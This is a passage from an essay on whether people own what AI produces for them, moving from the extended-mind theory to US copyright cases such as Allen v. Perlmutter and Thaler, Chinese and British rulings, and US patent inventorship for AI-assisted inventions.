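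Stanković and colleagues add that people may have reported less ownership because they had written less of the essay. If so, their reports were accurate. This weakens the study as evidence of damage to the mind but makes the answers more useful here, because it suggests people can tell the model's contribution from their own.

A defender of the extended mind can reply to both experiments. Otto couldn't quote his notebook with the cover closed, and Clark and Chalmers expect performance to drop when someone loses an external part of her mind, as it would if she lost part of her brain. They also argue that how remembering feels doesn't affect whether something is a belief. These points are fair, so the experiments can't refute the theory, but a user who did feel a text was hers couldn't offer that feeling as proof either.

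### Remembering and searching

The argument gives good support for treating stored information as the user's own. If Ruth told her assistant about the walnuts, relies on it and can easily get the fact back, there is little reason to treat that fact differently from something she remembers.

It also supports counting some searches as the user's own. The Tetris player decides on each rotation, sees the result and judges whether the shape fits, so the button only speeds up her own search. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, some theorists think a tool becomes part of a person's thinking because the person handles it in this way. Ruth, by contrast, sent the planner one sentence, and it produced and compared the possibilities without her.

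This difference matters because Clark himself holds that in extended thinking the living organism "remains the core and currently the most active element", as quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*. That is true of Otto but doubtful of Ruth while the planner is searching. The same article suggests that a system could have a machine at its centre and people as the extension. If connection alone were enough to make two things one mind, Ruth's birthday wishes would count as the planner's as much as the planner's search would count as hers.

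Ruth doesn't watch her own brain search either, just as the driver with the parcel didn't choose which streets came to mind. But her brain searches as it does because of her own past, while the planner searches as it does mostly because of training that had nothing to do with her. If she and an assistant had adapted to each other for many years, the case would be harder, and the idea of the extended mind might then cover some of the assistant's searching too.

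Even then, Ruth would not have endorsed everything it found. She might think of a cruel joke for her sister's birthday and drop the idea at once. The joke would have come from her own mind even though she never planned to use it.

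## Copyright and patents in what AI produces from a prompt

Nobody is likely to object if Ruth calls her planner's idea her own. But to stop other people from copying a picture she made with AI, she needs copyright. Copyright initially belongs to the picture's author, so a court may have to decide whether she is its author.

The leading American case is *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, a program that turns written prompts into pictures. The picture won first place in its category at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office's court brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026), describes how he made it. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney produced four pictures. He picked one, had the program generate four variations on its style and composition, and picked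 one of those. He then enlarged it, used Photoshop to fix flaws and improve details, and enlarged it again.

Allen applied to register copyright in the picture in September 2022. He named himself as the sole author and did not mention AI. The picture had been in the news, so the Office soon learned that he had used Midjourney and asked for his prompts. He would describe them only in general terms, because revealing them might be like explaining a magic trick. They included the subject, tone, colours, composition and period style.

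The examiner agreed that Allen's edits added something creative, and offered to consider registering them if he disclaimed the parts Midjourney had generated. Allen wanted copyright in the whole picture. The Office refused and turned down two requests to reconsider, and he sued in September 2024. The Office has registered thousands of works made partly with AI, so his use of it was not by itself the obstacle.

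The case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Another law firm, McBrayer, had expected a ruling by the end of September, but there was no report of one by early December. A win for Allen might not settle whether the picture gets registered, because the Office argues that the court could only tell it to reconsider his application, not to register the picture.

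An earlier case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, settled that a machine can't be the author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register a picture and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. One reason is that copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, which makes no sense for a program. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Faegre Drinker notes. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he built and used the program, but the appeals court did not consider this argument because he had not made it to the Copyright Office. The case leaves open how much a person has to contribute, which is what Allen's case is about.

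### The comparison with photography

Allen argues that using AI is no different from using a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*. He relies on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case. A printing company had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde and argued that a photograph has no author because a machine makes it. The Court disagreed because the picture came from Sarony's own ideas. He had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies and light, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

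The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that an author can use a machine, but says that nothing in Allen's description of his prompts amounts to posing a sitter or arranging the light. It adds that photographers don't own everything in their pictures either. In a later case, a court held that the copyright in a photograph of a man carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church.

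Still, photographers have to do very little. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes an example from the Office's own manual, in which ten members of a photography club take pictures of the Washington Monument on the same afternoon. Some of the pictures are remarkably similar, but the Office will register all ten. (Authors Alliance illustrates this with an AI picture of the delighted photographers, which nobody can register.)

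The Supreme Court held in 1991 that copyright rewards originality rather than hard work, so the effort of writing 624 prompts does not earn a copyright. A photographer who presses a button once does get one, which may seem unfair. The better argument for her is that she decides where to stand, when to press the button and how much light to let in, and each decision directly affects the picture, as when she steps to the left and the monument moves to the right in the frame.

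Allen also cites an article claiming that Sarony's assistants staged the scene and operated the camera. The Office calls this irrelevant because the Court did not consider it. That is a fair answer about what the case decided, but if the article is right, Sarony delegated some of the work in the best-known example of a photographer's control.

### What the prompt leaves out

The strongest evidence against Allen comes from Midjourney's instructions, in which the company warns users that "anything you leave out will be randomized". In one of the examples there, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pictures of a green ceramic pitcher shaped like an owl, but the exact shape, the shade of green and the eye colour varied widely.

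The program also failed to follow parts of some prompts. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four bunnies. Several had high ears, one was missing an ear and at least one looked unhappy. According to the instructions, someone who asks for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake.

The Office couldn't compare Allen's final prompt with his picture because he kept the prompt secret. It points out that he never claimed to have specified the number of people, the colours of their dresses or where the light came from.

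The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) describes a prompt that the Office's staff gave to Google's Gemini. It asked for a professional photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, with a long list of terms for the lighting and focus. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini filled in the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, which the prompt didn't mention, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different picture. The Office concluded that such gaps show the user's lack of control over how the program turns an idea into a picture.

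The missing wood is weaker evidence for this than the cat's breed. Image models have improved since January 2025, and a better one could follow every instruction in the prompt, but it would still have to pick a breed because the prompt doesn't specify one.

Midjourney's output is also only partly "randomized." The program starts each picture from random visual noise, but its training determines how it turns the noise into a picture. One user asked for an elderly woman in a spaceship and got one who was not elderly. That may have been chance, or the program may tend to depict women in science fiction as young.

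Midjourney users can remove most of the randomness by fixing the seed, a number that determines the initial noise. Repeating a prompt with the same seed gives nearly the same picture. Fixing the seed adds little control, because nobody can tell from a number like 123 what the picture will look like. Repeatability is therefore a poor test of authorship, and the Office rightly says that the test is the degree of human control rather than the predictability of the result.

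The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Copyright Office that a person should count as the author of a picture if her instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect her original conception. But it is hard to say how much she would own. If her copyright covered everything her prompt could produce, the writer of "celadon owl pitcher" would come close to owning the idea of a green owl pitcher. The Kernochan Center, a copyright institute at Columbia University, warned that such broad protection would be almost a copyright in a method of making images, which the Copyright Act rules out. This objection is much weaker against someone who wrote a long prompt and claims only one picture.

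### Choosing one picture out of 2,496

Allen's 624 prompts produced four pictures each, or 2,496 in all, not counting the variations. The U.S. Copyright Office rejects authorship by adoption, the idea that a picture like Allen's belongs to the user because the user chose it. It compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. Daniel Gervais, a law professor who submitted comments to the Office, made the comparison that going into a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset, and finding one, would not make him its painter. Allen concedes that picking up a shell on a beach may not make it yours.

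An association of Christian publishers argued the opposite. It said that a user who keeps entering prompts until the picture matches what she wants is like a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it matches her vision.

Rejecting pictures gives more control than the Copyright Office acknowledges. Suppose Allen had wanted ten particular features, such as a round window and a figure in red, and each appeared independently in half the pictures. About one picture in 1,024 would have all ten, so he could expect to find two or three among his 2,496 pictures. Those features would be in the final picture because he wanted them there. But twenty such features would appear together in only about one picture in a million. His picture has far more than twenty details, so he must have accepted most of them as the AI produced them.

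He also controlled only the features he was looking for. If he just went through the pictures until one appealed to him, he endorsed its details without having asked for them.

Allen replies that the law has long protected lucky accidents. He cites a 1951 case about engravings copied from old paintings, in which the court remarked that bad eyesight or a clap of thunder might make a copyist depart from the original, and that the copyist could adopt the change as his own. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, this remark was not part of the decision and applied only to marks the copyist had made himself. That reading is reasonable, but it makes authorship depend on who physically made the marks. The Office otherwise bases authorship on control, and a copyist startled by thunder does not control the change he makes.

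The painter Jackson Pollock is an easier case for the Copyright Office. He couldn't control where every drop of paint landed, but he chose the colours and the number of layers, and he placed each addition with his own body movements.

The Office's arguments may not apply to the tools many people now use. A footnote in its brief sets aside models released since early 2025 that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. It says there is no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that at each stage he could only accept or reject a whole picture. The variations are a partial exception, since they kept the style and composition of the picture he had picked. If he could have told the program to make one dress red and change nothing else, he could have gotten his ten features with about ten instructions instead of a thousand pictures.

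In its 2025 report, the Office accepted that its answer might change if users one day have more control over the result. It also saw a trend toward less control, because some programs rewrite a user's prompt before making the picture, which takes the result further from what the user wrote.

### Commissioned artists

The U.S. Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. A collector may give a painter general directions and turn down several attempts before accepting one, but the painter still made the painting.

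The main precedent is *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*. The Community, a group that campaigned for homeless people in Washington, commissioned the sculptor James Earl Reid to make a sculpture of a homeless family. The group came up with the idea and gave Reid detailed suggestions, and both sides later claimed the copyright. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that Reid, an independent contractor rather than an employee, was an author because he had designed and made the figures. A year earlier, an appeals court had said that commissioning the work and making detailed suggestions did not make the group an author too.

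Someone who gives instructions can be the author if they leave nothing important for others to decide. In one case, a man had a printer combine a set of maps. The man was the author because he specified the work in such detail that the printer only had to carry it out.

The comparison with commissions explains why Allen might not be the author, but Midjourney can't be the author in the way Reid could. A sculptor who owns the copyright can sell it to his client. Midjourney can't own a copyright, so if Allen doesn't either, the unedited picture has no author and copyright law lets anyone copy it.

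The U.S. Copyright Office sees an important difference between hiring a human artist and prompting an AI. It says a client can oversee, direct and understand a human artist's contribution, which can sometimes make them joint authors. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* objects that the Office does not clearly explain why an AI user couldn't also direct the process, if she can show enough influence on the result. This objection will become more important as step-by-step editing improves.

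American law does not always require an author to control anything. If Tom drew a logo as part of his job, Nadia's company would legally be its author, even if nobody had told him what to draw. This rule for "works made for hire" determines who owns what employees make. Allen can't rely on it because, as the Copyright Office explains, an AI system can't be an author or enter into a contract.

### Contributions that count

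The U.S. Copyright Office protects some of what people contribute to an AI picture. Two of its examples come from the artist Kris Kashtanova, who made the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* with Midjourney and later had an AI program turn a hand-drawn picture of a face with roses into a realistic image.

| What the person did | What copyright covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote and revised prompts | Nothing in the picture, with current tools | Allen's picture before he edited it |
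| Picked one result | Nothing | The same picture |
| Supplied a drawing that remains visible in the result | The parts of the drawing that remain visible | Kashtanova's face with roses |
| Arranged AI pictures with her own text | The text and the arrangement | *Zarya of the Dawn* |
| Edited the result creatively | The edits | Allen's Photoshop work, if it was creative enough |

Kashtanova disclaimed the realistic lips, rosebuds and shadows that the program had added to the drawing, so the registration covers only the outline of the face, the arrangement of the stems and other features from the original drawing. But when someone had a program repaint his photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the Office refused to register the result because it didn't contain enough human authorship.

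The Office also lets people use AI as an assistant without losing any protection, for instance to remove a stranger from the background of a photograph. Mondaq points out that the program has to invent something to fill the gap, and that the photographer has no more control over the result than Allen had over his picture. The patch is usually small, though, and most photographers would accept anything that didn't attract attention. The objection is stronger if the stranger was standing in front of somebody's face, because the program would have to invent part of the portrait.

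### Answers from China and Britain

The Beijing Internet Court was more willing to credit the user in *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023. Li had used the image program Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and Liu, a blogger, used the picture without permission to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li was the author because his prompts had shaped how the woman looked, his settings had shaped the composition, and he had kept adjusting both until he was satisfied. It awarded him 500 yuan. The settings included the seed, whose effect Li could discover only by trying it, so the court accepted some choices as authorship that the American office would compare to rolling dice.

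Chinese courts required more evidence of authorship in 2025. A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because the designer could neither document the creative process nor reproduce the pictures. The Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim to a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant had kept no records and could only reconstruct the process later. Under these rulings, a user can still be the author but has to prove that they shaped the picture. Allen might therefore lose in China too, unless he was willing to show the court his prompts.

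British law protects pictures that have no human author. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work as its author, and protection lasts for 50 years after the work was made. That person doesn't need to have controlled any of the work's details, so Allen could rely on this rule even if he accepted everything the US Copyright Office says about prompts.

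Midjourney's makers might have a competing claim, though, because the picture also depended on arrangements they made. In 2006 an English judge held that the designer of an arcade pool game had made the arrangements necessary for the images displayed during play, and that the player was not an author. The case is only a rough guide to AI pictures, because the player was trying to win a game, whereas Allen was trying to make a picture.

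In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the UK government said it was inclined to abolish the British rule unless it received evidence that the rule was useful.

### Inventing with AI

Under United States patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, even if someone else built it. Conceiving it means forming a definite idea of the complete, working invention. Thaler tested patent law as well, by naming an AI system as the inventor of a food container and a warning light. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor.

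In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on inventions made with AI. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and the test is whether a person conceived the invention. In its guidance from the previous year, the office had used a test for joint inventors, which required the person's contribution to be significant. The office dropped that test for cases where one person works with an AI system, because a tool can't be a joint inventor.

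Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a compound that blocks a certain enzyme, and it returns a structure that works. She did not conceive the compound by asking for it. In a 1991 case about the gene for a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, an appeals court held that an inventor has not conceived a gene if she knows only what it does. She must also know its structure, or another way to distinguish it from other genes, and how to obtain it.

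Once the chemist has read and understood the answer, she has a complete idea of the compound, so she could argue that she conceived it at that moment. Chemists who find a compound by experiment can make a similar argument, since they often don't know what they are looking for until they have it. If an AI system is just laboratory equipment, her case looks much like theirs. The opposing argument is that she learned the idea from the program's output, and someone who learns of an invention from a colleague is not its inventor. Calling AI a tool does not settle which comparison is better.

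Her position would be stronger if she had suggested the part of the molecule that attaches to the enzyme and used the system to test variations. Like Allen, she would benefit from keeping records.

### Why the laws differ

Copyright protects the expression of an idea but leaves the idea free for everyone to use, and Allen's prompts fail because they contain too little expression. The chemist's request fails under patent law, which protects a technical idea no matter who writes it down, because the request states a goal without a way of reaching it.

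The laws also differ in whom they are meant to encourage. The American Constitution lets Congress protect the work of "authors", and the Copyright Office saw no good case for giving AI pictures extra protection. The court in *Li v. Liu* wanted to encourage people to create with new tools. The British rule gives the rights to whoever arranged for the work to be made, which may suit a company that paid for a picture with no human author. Countries could choose different policies and still agree about what Allen did.

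Control over expression is therefore a reasonable way to decide who owns a picture, but a poor guide to what anyone intended. The group that commissioned Reid got the sculpture of a homeless family it intended to have, but was not the sculpture's author. The engraver who flinched at the thunder could be the author of a line he did not mean to draw.

It is also a poor guide to who should answer for the result. Suppose one of the figures in Allen's picture were a close copy of another artist's work. If he sold prints, he could be liable for infringement even if he had never seen the original, because American law does not require a seller to know that he is selling copies. Saying that Midjourney had drawn the figure would not help him. Similarly, someone who has a chatbot write a blackmail letter from a one-line prompt and then sends it is guilty of blackmail, even though she may have no copyright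 in the letter.
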